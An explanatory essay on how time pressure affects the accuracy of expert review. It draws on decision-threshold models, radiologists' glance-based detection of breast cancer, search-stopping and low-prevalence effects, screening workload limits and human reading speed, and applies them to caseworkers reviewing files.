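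They put more weight on an experiment by Hanks and colleagues, who measured an urgency signal in the neurons of monkeys judging moving dots. The researchers put the measured signal into the model without adjusting it to fit the animals' choices, and the model still reproduced the size of time pressure's effect on those choices.

For humans, the best argument against a fixed threshold is that accuracy in Murphy's experiment fell steeply with time, yet people missed hardly any deadlines. With a fixed threshold, varying drift can produce such a steep fall only if many cases have almost no drift. Those cases take longest, so they should have led to many missed deadlines. A fixed threshold low enough to avoid the missed deadlines would not produce such a steep fall in accuracy.

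In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025), four people judged the direction of moving dots in trials of varying difficulty. They gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for each error, and tried to earn as many points per minute as they could. Halfway through, the researchers added a deadline to half the trials without telling the participants. If the deadline passed, the trial ended, as it would have if the participant had blinked. Three of the four sped up markedly within the first session, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. On trials where the dots had no overall direction, response times fell by about a third.

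Kira and colleagues then inferred the thresholds from the response times, without assuming any particular shape. The thresholds fell with time for all four people even before the change, and were lower after it. Their shapes differed from person to person, but all four people earned points at about 99% of the best possible rate. A falling threshold makes sense here even without a deadline, because a decision that is still unresolved after a while is probably a hard one, on which watching longer will add little.

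This is good evidence that people adjust to the downside of taking longer, but weaker evidence about the shape of the adjustment. The method assumes that all trials with equally strong motion have the same drift. That assumption rules out the sceptics' explanation in advance, so the method attributes any remaining loss of accuracy with time to the thresholds.

Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, show that conclusions about thresholds can depend heavily on such assumptions. They reanalysed an experiment in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of images worth known amounts of money. The original researchers had fitted a model with thresholds that stayed fixed during each choice, and concluded that people deliberately lower their thresholds for difficult choices. When Ritz and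 colleagues let the thresholds fall during each choice, the model fitted far better, and difficult choices now had slightly higher thresholds, if anything. They then simulated a decision process in which difficulty had no influence on the threshold, and fitting the original model to the simulated answers still produced lower thresholds for difficult choices.

The warning is about how researchers interpret a fitted threshold. The data do favour a threshold that falls under a deadline. The comparison was slightly biased towards falling thresholds, but the bias was only about a tenth of the difference found in the real data. Someone who fitted a fixed-threshold model to a log of review times could make the same mistake by concluding that reviewers demand less evidence for difficult files, when in fact they are only running out of time.

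Either kind of threshold may also be a simplification. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026) notes that models like these mainly describe a person's average rule, because they need many trials to produce an estimate. An individual might stop for different reasons on different trials.

### Evidence that has to be found

Moving dots suit this model unusually well because, as Kira and colleagues explain, the evidence in each trial has constant quality and each moment's sample is effectively independent of the last. The participant only has to keep watching. According to the formula for a fixed viewing time, sensitivity rises most steeply at the beginning, so the minimum informative time is no more than the time it takes to see the display and respond. That time was between 0.19 and 0.32 seconds for the four people in the experiment.

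A case file supplies evidence much less evenly. The first several pages may be the same whether the decision is right or wrong, while a single date of birth later in the file may settle the question. Reading the date again adds almost nothing, because the second reading is not an independent sample. Experiments in which people have to ask for each piece of evidence are a little closer to reviewing a file. In *Indecision and recency-weighted evidence integration in non-clinical and clinical settings* (2026), participants became readier to decide with each draw, beyond the effect of the strength of the evidence they had drawn. But every draw in such a task is relevant, and a page in a case file may not be.

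The drift is zero until the reviewer reaches something that distinguishes a right proposal from a wrong one. Random variation can still carry the total to a threshold, but it does so equally often for right and wrong proposals. A threshold that falls steadily from the moment the file opens makes these premature verdicts more likely, because it drops while the reviewer is still looking for the evidence.

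Suppose the caseworker has 126 seconds for a file, and the payslip that would expose an error takes three minutes to find. Karşılar and colleagues explain that when a display contains no signal, answering with little or no delay earns the most. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that the payslip cannot be found in time gains nothing by searching for two minutes, and would do better to accept the decision at once and spend the time on a file they can finish.

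## What experts see in half a second

A caseworker has to go through a file page by page, but all the evidence in a picture is visible at once. People can tell natural scenes from man-made ones after looking for as little as 16 milliseconds, according to *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes*. Such a short look gives them the gist, the overall impression of an image before any search.

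Radiologists sometimes say that a scan looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. If that feeling is right more often than chance, even a review that lasts less than a second can add information.

### Flashing X-rays at radiologists

In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short for a deliberate search. The radiologists correctly sorted about 70% of them into normal and abnormal, according to *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023). *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) gives the radiologists' d′, a measure of how well they told normal from abnormal, as 1.0, compared with 2.5 when they could look freely. If they favored neither answer, a d′ of 2.5 would mean about 89% correct.

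How much radiologists can detect at a glance depends heavily on the disease. In *Lung lesions* (1988), Oestmann and colleagues compared viewing times for lung cancers. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, radiologists who looked for a quarter of a second caught 70% of obvious cancers but only 30% of subtle ones (d′ of about 1.4 and 0.3). With unlimited time, they caught 98% of obvious cancers and 74% of subtle ones.

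The best-known recent experiments use mammograms. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with 49 breast radiologists, which excluded the more obvious cancers. Each radiologist stared at a cross, saw a mammogram for 500 milliseconds, and then saw a blank white shape that stopped further visual processing of the image. The radiologist then rated how abnormal the mammogram had looked, from 0 to 100. For whole mammograms, d′ was slightly above 1. People with no medical training had performed at chance in an earlier experiment with quarter-second flashes.

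The radiologists saw each image for only half a second, but they could take as long as they wanted to choose a rating. They also knew what to look for and were already looking at the right part of the screen. A reviewer who opens a file, judges it and clicks "accept" within half a second has none of these advantages.

### Something is wrong, but where?

Evans and colleagues also asked the radiologists to click on the most likely location of the abnormality. When both breasts were on the screen, 21% of clicks landed in the area around the cancer. Random clicking would have put 18% there, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. The radiologists' clicks were no more accurate when they were more confident that something was wrong.

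More surprisingly, the radiologists could often identify women with cancer from the healthy breast. When they saw a single breast, d′ was 1.16 if it contained the cancer and about 0.6 if the cancer was in the other one. They also did slightly better than chance, with a d′ between 0.33 and 0.40, when they saw only a lesion-free patch of tissue about an eighth the size of a breast. If eight such patches supplied independent evidence, combining them would multiply d′ by √8, to about 0.9 to 1.1. That is close to what the radiologists achieved with a whole breast, so a weak signal spread throughout the tissue could account for their performance.

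The signal seems to be in the fine texture. Blurring the fine detail reduced d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, while removing the coarse structure hardly affected it. The radiologists' ratings had almost no correlation with breast density, a known risk factor for cancer, so density probably isn't the signal.

Other researchers suspect that radiologists know more about where an abnormality is than their clicks suggest. In *Finding cancer in mammograms* (2018), Carrigan and colleagues found that radiologists could locate abnormalities better than chance after 250 milliseconds. They point out that imprecise clicks understate people's ability to locate things, and that some correct detections are lucky guesses, made with no idea of the location. A later experiment, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, found that a chest X-ray shown for 200 milliseconds drew radiologists' attention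 towards a nodule even when it was irrelevant to their task. The X-ray did not have this effect on people without radiological training.

The disagreement arises partly because Carrigan's mammograms contained a single mass and the researchers had removed distractions such as large calcifications. A glance probably gives a rough location for some lesions, but that can't explain the results for the healthy breast, which has no lesion to locate.

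A radiologist who flags the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast is right that she has cancer, even though the image doesn't show it. The same can happen with mammograms taken before a cancer is visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms that had been read as normal from women who later developed the disease. Radiologists can do only slightly better than chance on such images. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, cite a d′ of 0.22 from earlier work.

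A reviewer can tell at a glance that a case is riskier than average without spotting any particular fault. That impression is informative enough for a caseworker to set a file aside for a proper look, but not enough to correct the file or explain to a colleague what is wrong with it.

### How reliable is a first impression?

In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 experienced readers, nearly all radiologists, rated the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart. They saw each image for half a second. The set included 40 normal images, 80 earlier images from women who later developed cancer, and 40 images with hard-to-detect cancers that one of the two original screeners had missed.

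As a group, the readers were about equally accurate in both rounds. Given one cancer image and one normal image, they would have rated the cancer image as more abnormal about 73% of the time in the first round and 72% in the second. Individual readers ranged from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 87%.

But the readers often gave the same image a different rating the second time. The median weighted kappa between a reader's two sets of ratings was 0.478, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Different readers agreed even less. The intraclass correlation between them was 0.31, so differences between the images accounted for only about a third of the variation in ratings.

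Averaging the ratings of all 39 readers removed nearly all of this noise, and the correlation between the two rounds rose to 0.96. The images therefore do contain something stable that experts respond to, even though a single expert's glance is a poor measurement of it. (A stable average need not be an accurate one, of course. Thirty-nine people can share a mistake.)

A high abnormality rating was much more informative than a low one. On average, the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal included 11 cancers and 2 normal images. The 20 rated least abnormal included 5 cancers and 4 normal images, and 20 images picked at random would also have included 5 cancers. If the ratings of cancers and healthy images had followed bell curves of the same shape, a very low rating should have been about as reassuring as a very high one was alarming. A given reader probably saw no sign of many of the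 cancers in half a second, so those images looked as healthy as the healthy ones.

A reviewer who quickly approves a file because nothing stood out is relying on the kind of first impression that was least informative here.

Gandomkar and colleagues report from their earlier work that the radiologists who did best with images flashed for half a second were not necessarily the best at ordinary reading.

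### What a longer look adds

Looking for longer does not seem to strengthen the gist, which suggests that it does not take time to build up. Raat and colleagues compared 16 radiologists who saw each mammogram for 500 milliseconds with 11 others who could look for as long as they liked, but were asked to report a gut feeling and not to search for abnormalities. The extra time made no consistent difference. The groups were small and separate, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign of the large gain that normally comes with free viewing.

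In *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* (2023), Park, Azer and colleagues showed a mammogram for 500 milliseconds to 13 experienced readers of medical images and 13 people with little or no experience. Participants rated it, then saw it again for 2,500 milliseconds, which gave them time to search, and rated it again. The experienced group improved much more on the second look.

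Park and colleagues fitted a model that divides performance into a graded overall impression and an all-or-nothing detection of a particular lesion. The overall impression was stronger in the experienced group, with a d′ of 0.47 against 0.32. Both values are low partly because the "normal" images contained benign lumps or calcifications, so the task was to tell harmless findings from cancers. The overall impression did not clearly improve with the longer look, and the improvement in performance came mostly from detecting particular lesions. This division depends on the model being right. Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the image twice, since everyone saw the short exposure first.

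Both results suggest that the speed-accuracy curve for a mammogram has two parts. Accuracy rises rapidly in the first half second, to a d′ of about 1, and further improvement requires a search. Kundel and Nodine thought that the first glance helped the search by directing the eyes to suspicious places. However, Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 250-millisecond preview of the image did not improve the search that followed.

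### A half-second screening programme

A d′ of 1 is less useful than it sounds when the disease is rare. Suppose 20,000 women attend screening, 100 of them (0.5%) have cancer, and a radiologist looks at each mammogram for half a second. With a neutral criterion, the hit rate is 0.69 and the false-alarm rate is 0.31.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| No cancer | 6,169 | 13,731 | 19,900 |

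About 1 in 90 of the 6,238 women flagged has cancer, compared with 1 in 444 of those passed and 1 in 200 of the whole group. The half-second look therefore adds information, but it would send nearly a third of healthy women for further tests and still miss 31 cancers.

Even with a stricter standard for flagging, half-second readings would miss many more cancers than ordinary screening does. According to Evans and colleagues, screening in North America recalls about 10% of women and misses 20–30% of cancers. A radiologist who saw each image for half a second and flagged only 10% of healthy women would miss 61% of cancers.

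A radiologist with a d′ of 1 who wanted only the most correct verdicts would pass virtually everyone, because fewer than one cancer in a million would look bad enough to flag. Screening programmes flag more readily than that because missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. But in a review where missing an error and raising a false alarm are equally bad, and errors are as rare as cancers are in screening, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 would do about as well by approving everything without looking.

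The glance could be more useful for deciding which images to read first or which should get a second reader. Every image would still need a full reading, because 31 of the 100 cancers are in images that looked fine at a glance.

### Can people learn to do this with other material?

Untrained people can't do what the radiologists do, and training them is difficult. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), 15 people viewed 720 mammograms in each of nine sessions. After each mammogram, they learned whether it was normal or abnormal, but not where the problem was. Their average d′ on half-second flashes rose from 0.27 to 0.38, then fell to 0.26 at a test at least a week later. The change could have been due to chance. Nine people who had improved during training did significantly better on the test afterwards, but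 they too lost most of the gain. The training had a clearer effect on the criterion, since participants became more willing to call a mammogram abnormal and remained so at the final test.

Skin samples under a microscope seem easier. DiGirolamo and colleagues trained 20 students to recognise normal skin and four kinds of disease, highlighting the diseased area after each answer. A similar programme had taken medical students only about 17 minutes. Afterwards, the students saw samples for half a second and did better than chance at both detecting disease and naming its type. Some of the test images had also appeared in the training, which may have helped. Still, a glance can evidently be enough to identify a disease as well as detect it, at least when the categories look different enough.

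The skill probably requires practice with the specific material. In *Layered Development of Visual Search Expertise in Architects*, expert architects were no better than novices at finding abnormalities in X-rays, although they were searching the images rather than seeing them flashed briefly. Among the readers tested by Gandomkar and colleagues, years of experience made no difference, but those who read more screening cases each week or had performed more biopsies were slightly better at detecting cancers at a glance. These were the only two significant correlations out of 39, about as many as chance would produce, but Raat and Evans cite an earlier study that also found a link with the number of cases read.

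Specialists in radiology can form a useful first impression because disease changes the texture of tissue, radiologists see thousands of images a year, and biopsies eventually show who was right. A caseworker may see as many files but might never hear about the wrong decisions they accepted, and so has little chance to learn what wrong decisions look like.

Results from radiology can't establish whether experts get a useful gist from forms, code or prose. A direct test would show pages to experienced caseworkers and newcomers for half a second each, with known errors in half of the pages, and compare each group's hit rate (h) with its false-alarm rate (f). The result would depend on the type of error. An empty signature box or a badly indented block of code changes how the whole page looks, and an expert might well notice it. One wrong digit in a date of birth barely changes the page's appearance,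 so the caseworker would have to read the date to catch it.

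## Searching an image and deciding when to stop

A radiologist may sense within half a second that something is wrong with a mammogram, but finding it takes longer. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so the radiologist has to look at one part of the image after another and decide each time whether anything there looks abnormal and whether it matters.

Guided Search is a prominent model of how people look for things. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, the model holds that attention moves from one target-like object to the next until the person finds a target or decides to quit. Most images in a screening programme are normal, meaning they contain no target, so the time spent on them depends largely on when the person decides to stop.

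### Looking, recognising and dismissing

Eye tracking can show roughly why a radiologist missed an abnormality. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual classification. In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never rest on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they rest on it too briefly to take in its features (less than 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of image). In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for long enough but dismisses it.

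More time could help a radiologist who never looked at the tumour, but it would probably help less if the radiologist looked at it for two seconds and mistook it for a harmless shadow.

Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to perception, meaning they didn't notice something that was visible in hindsight. But hospitals don't track radiologists' eyes during routine work, and Waite and colleagues point out that in practice people call every missed abnormality a perceptual error. The figure therefore includes some abnormalities that radiologists saw and dismissed, so it overstates how many errors a longer search would prevent.

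Searching a whole image doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which students learned to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order. These students looked at more of each image than untrained students did, but interpreted the images no better.

People may also stop searching too soon because they have already found something. Brady cites a review of 1,269 errors discussed at a US Army medical centre, which attributed 22% of them to this "satisfaction of search". Stopping early may be only part of the explanation. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and Schartz reanalysed early experiments and found that radiologists became less accurate at detecting further abnormalities and also changed how much evidence they required to report one.

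### How long readings take

Mammograms in English screening usually take between half a minute and a minute. Bristow, Potterton and Lunt (2011), in *Every second counts*, timed 11 readers at a unit in Gateshead, who averaged 35 seconds for film and 40 seconds for digital images. In a much larger study, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 readers on mammograms from more than a million women. The median time was 36 seconds and the mean was 69, so a minority of cases took much longer than the rest. (The researchers worked from the times at which readers entered their decisions, and some of the long readings may include interruptions.)

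Images with more to search take longer to read. In *A comparison of reading times in full-field digital mammography*, four radiologists took a median of 17 seconds to read an ordinary mammogram and 66 seconds to read one made by tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of slices through the breast. These times exclude loading the images and writing the report.

Two studies of a shortened form of breast MRI measured accuracy as well as time. Both used the same 125 scans, of which 55 showed cancer. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2022) gave mammogram readers a day of training before the test. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2024) also told readers the right answer after each scan. The hit and false-alarm rates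 below are per breast, and d′ is calculated from them.

| Readers | Median time per scan | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, experienced with breast MRI | 86 seconds | 89% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 2022, new to it | 115 seconds | 83% | 18% | 1.9 |
| 2024, experienced with breast MRI | 56 seconds | 84% | 6% | 2.6 |
| 2024, new to it | 78 seconds | 82% | 7% | 2.4 |

In both years, the experienced readers were faster and more accurate. The 2024 readers were also faster than the 2022 readers and no worse at telling cancer from normal tissue, though 18 of the 43 had seen the same scans about two years earlier. Skill probably makes people both quick and accurate, so someone who plotted accuracy against time for all these readers might conclude that looking for longer makes people worse even if it doesn't.

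### Do slower readers find more?

The same problem affects a study of CT colonography, in which a radiologist searches a CT scan of the bowel for cancers and for polyps that might become cancerous. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,191 scans that seven radiologists read at two hospitals, and estimated reading times for 4,862 of them. The radiologists took 30.5 minutes on average to read a scan in which they found no polyp.

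Radiologists who spent longer than their colleagues on these apparently normal scans found more polyps. Each 16% increase in reading time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate. This probably means one percentage point, because the researchers modelled the rate itself. If so, the relative increase would be about a tenth, since doctors confirmed polyps in 10.3% of all the scans.

The study can't show that the extra time caused the extra detections. Nobody assigned radiologists to read slowly or quickly, and the comparison has only seven data points, one per radiologist. A careful radiologist might read slowly and also be better at recognising polyps. The times are also approximate. Obaro and colleagues measured the time between one signed report and the next, which included time spent examining organs other than the bowel.

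Comparing the two hospitals gives the opposite result. Radiologists at the faster hospital averaged 17.4 minutes on apparently normal scans and found confirmed polyps in 12.2% of patients. Those at the slower hospital averaged 34.6 minutes and found them in 9.5%. The hospitals had different software and possibly different patients, so the researchers compared each radiologist only with colleagues at the same hospital.

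Detection also fell during the day, from 12.3% for a radiologist's first colonography scan to 7.6% for the fifth and later ones. Hurrying can't fully explain this, because the time per scan stayed the same at the slower hospital. Obaro and colleagues suspect fatigue, though they could not rule out that staff had moved urgent cases to the front of the queue. They recommend at least 20 minutes per scan, roughly the average for the first scan of the day at the faster hospital. That makes it a reasonable working standard, but they did not test whether accuracy drops when radiologists spend less time.

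### Making radiologists read faster

In an experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They missed something major in 6 of the 60 scans they read at normal speed (10%) and 16 of the 60 they read quickly (27%). Four of the five did worse when hurried.

This is better evidence that time matters, because the same people read at both speeds. But the experiment was small, and people suddenly told to work twice as fast may do worse than people who have had months to adapt. We also can't determine from the miss rates whether the radiologists became less able to tell normal scans from abnormal ones or just more willing to call a scan normal.

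The second possibility does occur. In another experiment, 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds, and they raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of them reported in half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace.

In 2019, the radiologists Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin argued that nobody had found a credible link between speed and accuracy, as Radiology Business reported in *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* People who doubt that speed does harm point out that specialists read familiar kinds of scan both quickly and well. This is a strong objection to comparing fast radiologists with slow ones, but a much weaker objection to an experiment that compares the same radiologist at different speeds.

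Accuracy also does not necessarily keep rising with time. In a study of trainee radiologists, findings reported towards the end of a search were more likely to be false alarms than real abnormalities.

### Speeding up without being told to

Readers also speed up on their own. In the English mammogram data, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that average reading time fell from 73.7 seconds at the start of a session to 60.6 seconds by the 100th case and 55.1 by the 200th. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because readers raised fewer false alarms. Cancer detection did not clearly change.

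In part of the data, two readers went through the same cases in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went along, so the change was not due to easier cases coming later.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that long sessions do no harm and that readers should choose their own breaks, but the evidence on missed cancers is less reassuring. They estimate from English data that every five further cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, this compounds to a detection rate about 4% lower, with an interval from 11% lower to 2% higher. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. The English results are compatible with a 5% fall in detection.

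The two countries may also differ. English readers spend longer on each case, so they may lose less by speeding up.

During a session, readers seem to require more evidence before recalling a woman and to lower their quitting threshold, which is how long they will search before deciding that nothing is there. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues borrowed this explanation from research on searches for rare targets.

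### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search imitation luggage X-rays for targets that were present in either 50% or 1% of the images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites later experiments in which trained radiologists and airport security officers showed the effect too.

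A sensible searcher would do some of this too. For example, a searcher might take ten seconds on average to find a fault, if there is one, and be equally likely to find it in each further second. They never raise a false alarm, and they stop once the chance that they have overlooked a fault falls to 1%. If half of all items are faulty, they search for 46 seconds before giving up and miss 1% of faults. If 5% are faulty, they give up after 16 seconds and miss 19%. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is already 1% before they start, so they don't search and miss every fault. Someone who wants to catch a fixed share of faults must therefore search each item for just as long when faults are rare, even though nearly all of those searches will find nothing.

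Real searchers also learn when to stop from how quickly they usually find things. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports an experiment that tracked people's eyes and secretly inserted the target partway through a search, to control how long it took to find. People whose targets turned up after about two seconds gave up on target-free displays over three seconds (25%) sooner than people who searched without this manipulation. They also looked at fewer items than people whose targets turned up after four seconds. A reviewer who mostly catches obvious errors could similarly learn to stop before reaching the subtle ones.

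### Stopping sooner or demanding more evidence?

Researchers disagree about how much of the low-prevalence effect comes from giving up early. If people only inspected less of each image, hits and false alarms would fall in roughly equal proportion, and d′ would usually fall too. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found 58% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. That is a drop of about a third, while their false-alarm rate fell by four-fifths, from 2% to 0.4%. d′, calculated from these averages, stayed at about 2.3 or 2.4. Giving up early can't produce that pattern by itself, so people must also have demanded more evidence before reporting a target.

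Most other experiments support the same conclusion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis that attributed the effect to the criterion rather than to sensitivity, although early experiments with radiologists gave mixed results. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studied people who monitored a continuously changing display, which had no separate images to quit early. It attributes the effect there to how strongly an item has to register before people respond to it.

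The habit of answering "nothing there" can also contribute to errors. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, making people wait before answering reduced the shift in criterion. In another laboratory task, slowing people down had no apparent effect on their errors. A compulsory delay might prevent some hasty clicks, but it doesn't make people use the extra time to search.

Feedback about mistakes can make people more reluctant to report rare targets. When targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that an item was fine, so people learn not to expect targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on identifying abnormal blood cells in which novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count borderline cases as targets. A short burst of frequent targets with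 feedback made people more willing to report targets, even after targets became rare again.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, whose performance held up over a session when bags arrived at a low or medium rate but got worse when they arrived quickly.

### A legal limit on speed

The law rarely sets a minimum time for a review, but US rules on cervical smears come close. A screener examines cells on a glass slide under a microscope, and most slides are normal. Federal regulations in the eCFR bar anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours and require those 100 to take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit falls in proportion to the hours spent examining slides, so someone who does so for four hours may examine at most 50.

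The 4.8 minutes is an average. A screener may spend one minute on an easy slide and ten on a hard one, and could rush the slides that happen to contain cancer without breaking any rule. The regulations partly address this by making 100 slides an absolute maximum, which laboratories may not use as a target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener based on accuracy, which is checked in part by having someone re-examine 10% of the cases the screener called negative. The supervisor must reconsider that limit at least every six months.

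The Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), draft standards for New York State laboratories, would set a stricter limit of 80 cervical and other gynaecological slides in no less than eight hours, an average of at least six minutes each.

Machine assistance raises the daily limit. The machine selects parts of the slide for a person to examine, so the person may not need to search all of it. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, in CAP Today, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed 200 slides a day, again over at least eight hours, when it approved the first such device in 2003. That is 2.4 minutes per slide, half the time required without the machine. A rival device approved about five years later got a limit of 170. These workload limits don't show how many abnormal cells screeners miss at 2.4 minutes per slide compared with 4.8.

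### When AI marks the image

AI systems that mark suspicious areas on a scan often, but not always, save time. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, lists several studies that timed radiologists with and without AI. In one, the average reading time fell from 170 to 66 seconds. A second group of researchers reported falls from 423 to 185 seconds and from 250 to 130 seconds in successive studies. In another study, reading time barely changed, from 157 to 150 seconds, and in one, readings took longer with AI, at 4.66 minutes instead of 4.03. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because the studies defined reading time differently.

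A shorter reading could mean that the radiologist found the same abnormalities sooner, or that they stopped searching the unmarked parts of the image. The difference matters most for cancers that the AI misses. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and an AI marks 90 of the 100. A radiologist who accepts every correct mark and searches the rest of each image as well as before would find 8 of the remaining 10, for a total of 98. The real total would probably be lower, since cancers that an AI misses may be hard for people to find too. A radiologist who looks only at the marks would find 90. Looking only at the marks is faster than working alone and finds more cancers, so a hospital that compared only those two results would not notice that a full search would have found eight more.

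## Reading speed as a floor for reviewing text

Radiologists can get useful information from a whole mammogram in half a second. Text takes longer because a reader sees only about seven or eight letters clearly each time their eyes pause. This limits how much of a benefit claim a caseworker can read in 126 seconds, however good their judgment is.

### How fast people read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies of 18,573 people and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. Many textbooks give 300 as the normal rate, and people have used that figure to estimate how long contracts and legal cases take to read. One influential source for it was a table of ten skilled readers, probably all MIT undergraduates.

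Participants typically read a few hundred words, or for a minute or two, and in nearly all the studies they then answered easy questions about the text. In the 18 studies without questions, people read at an average of 265 words per minute. Most participants were university students, and Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of memorising facts. The figure of 238 words per minute is therefore the speed at which fairly well-educated people get the sense of a text. At that speed, they might not notice that an income on page 2 contradicts one on page 7.

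Brysbaert also left out some old reading tests that are a little closer to reviewing, in which students had to find a word that spoiled each paragraph. In one paragraph, someone goes downtown to buy shoes and realises at home that they forgot to go to the flower shop to get them. Students read easy paragraphs like this at about 309 words per minute, but read harder paragraphs at 212 words per minute on one test and between 130 and 154 on another. The harder text probably explains some of the difference, but the psychologist who ran many of the easy tests thought that the misplaced words in the harder ones were also difficult to notice in normal reading.

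Longer words slow people down. Brysbaert predicts the reading speed for an English text by multiplying 238 by 4.6 and dividing by the text's average word length in letters. For difficult passages with an average of 5.4 letters per word, the formula gives 203 words per minute, but readers in one experiment managed 182. A file full of words like "reassessment" and "entitlement" will probably take longer to read than its word count suggests.

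### Why people can't read much faster

A reader's eyes jump along the line and take in words only when they pause, about four times a second. At seven characters per pause, a reader covers 1,680 characters per minute, or 280 five-letter words with a space after each.

People can read passages of about 100 words much faster when the words appear one after another in the same place, so their eyes barely have to move. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, six of nine people reached 1,652 words per minute this way, the fastest the equipment allowed, and still answered at least three of four questions correctly. But people can't keep this up, which suggests that eye movements aren't the only limit on reading speed. When others read the first chapter of a George Orwell novel this way, with a button to pause the text, they averaged about 200 words per minute. People who read the chapter on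 paper were about as fast and understood it better.

The brain also needs time to turn words into meaning. Young adults can follow recorded speech sped up to about 260 words per minute, which is close to normal reading speed, so the same mental process may limit both reading and listening. Chen (1986), in *Effects of reading span and textual coherence on rapid-sequential reading*, found that people remembered the meaning and wording of texts better when the words were shown at 300 per minute than at 600.

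*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the research behind speed-reading courses and apps. It concludes that people are unlikely to double or triple their reading speed, from about 250 words per minute to between 500 and 750, and still understand a text as well. Reading practice and a better command of the language, including a larger vocabulary, do help.

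Smaller increases in reading speed are possible. Schwalm (2025), in *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading?*, controlled people's reading speed by presenting text line by line. Native English speakers still understood the text well at 360 words per minute, and their comprehension declined only at 405. In another experiment, German speakers read texts that contained some implausible words. At higher speeds, they reread those words less, although their general comprehension scores did not clearly fall. They may still have noticed that something was odd. But a reviewer who reads quickly could pass a quiz about a file without doing the rereading that would have exposed an error.

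### Converting words into seconds

The table covers the usual range of reading speeds, along with the 360 words per minute that Schwalm's native speakers could manage.

| | 175 words per minute | 238 | 300 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a 300-word letter | 103 seconds | 76 seconds | 60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Time to read a 3,000-word file | 17.1 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 10 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
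| Words read in 126 seconds | 368 | 500 | 630 | 756 |
| Words read in 20 seconds | 58 | 79 | 100 | 120 |
| Words read in 1.2 seconds | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

If each file has 3,000 words, a caseworker who reads at the average speed can read a sixth of a file in 126 seconds. Reading the whole file in that time would require 1,429 words per minute, and reading all 200 files at the average speed would take 42 hours rather than seven. Even at 360 words per minute, the caseworker would read only a quarter of each file in the time available.

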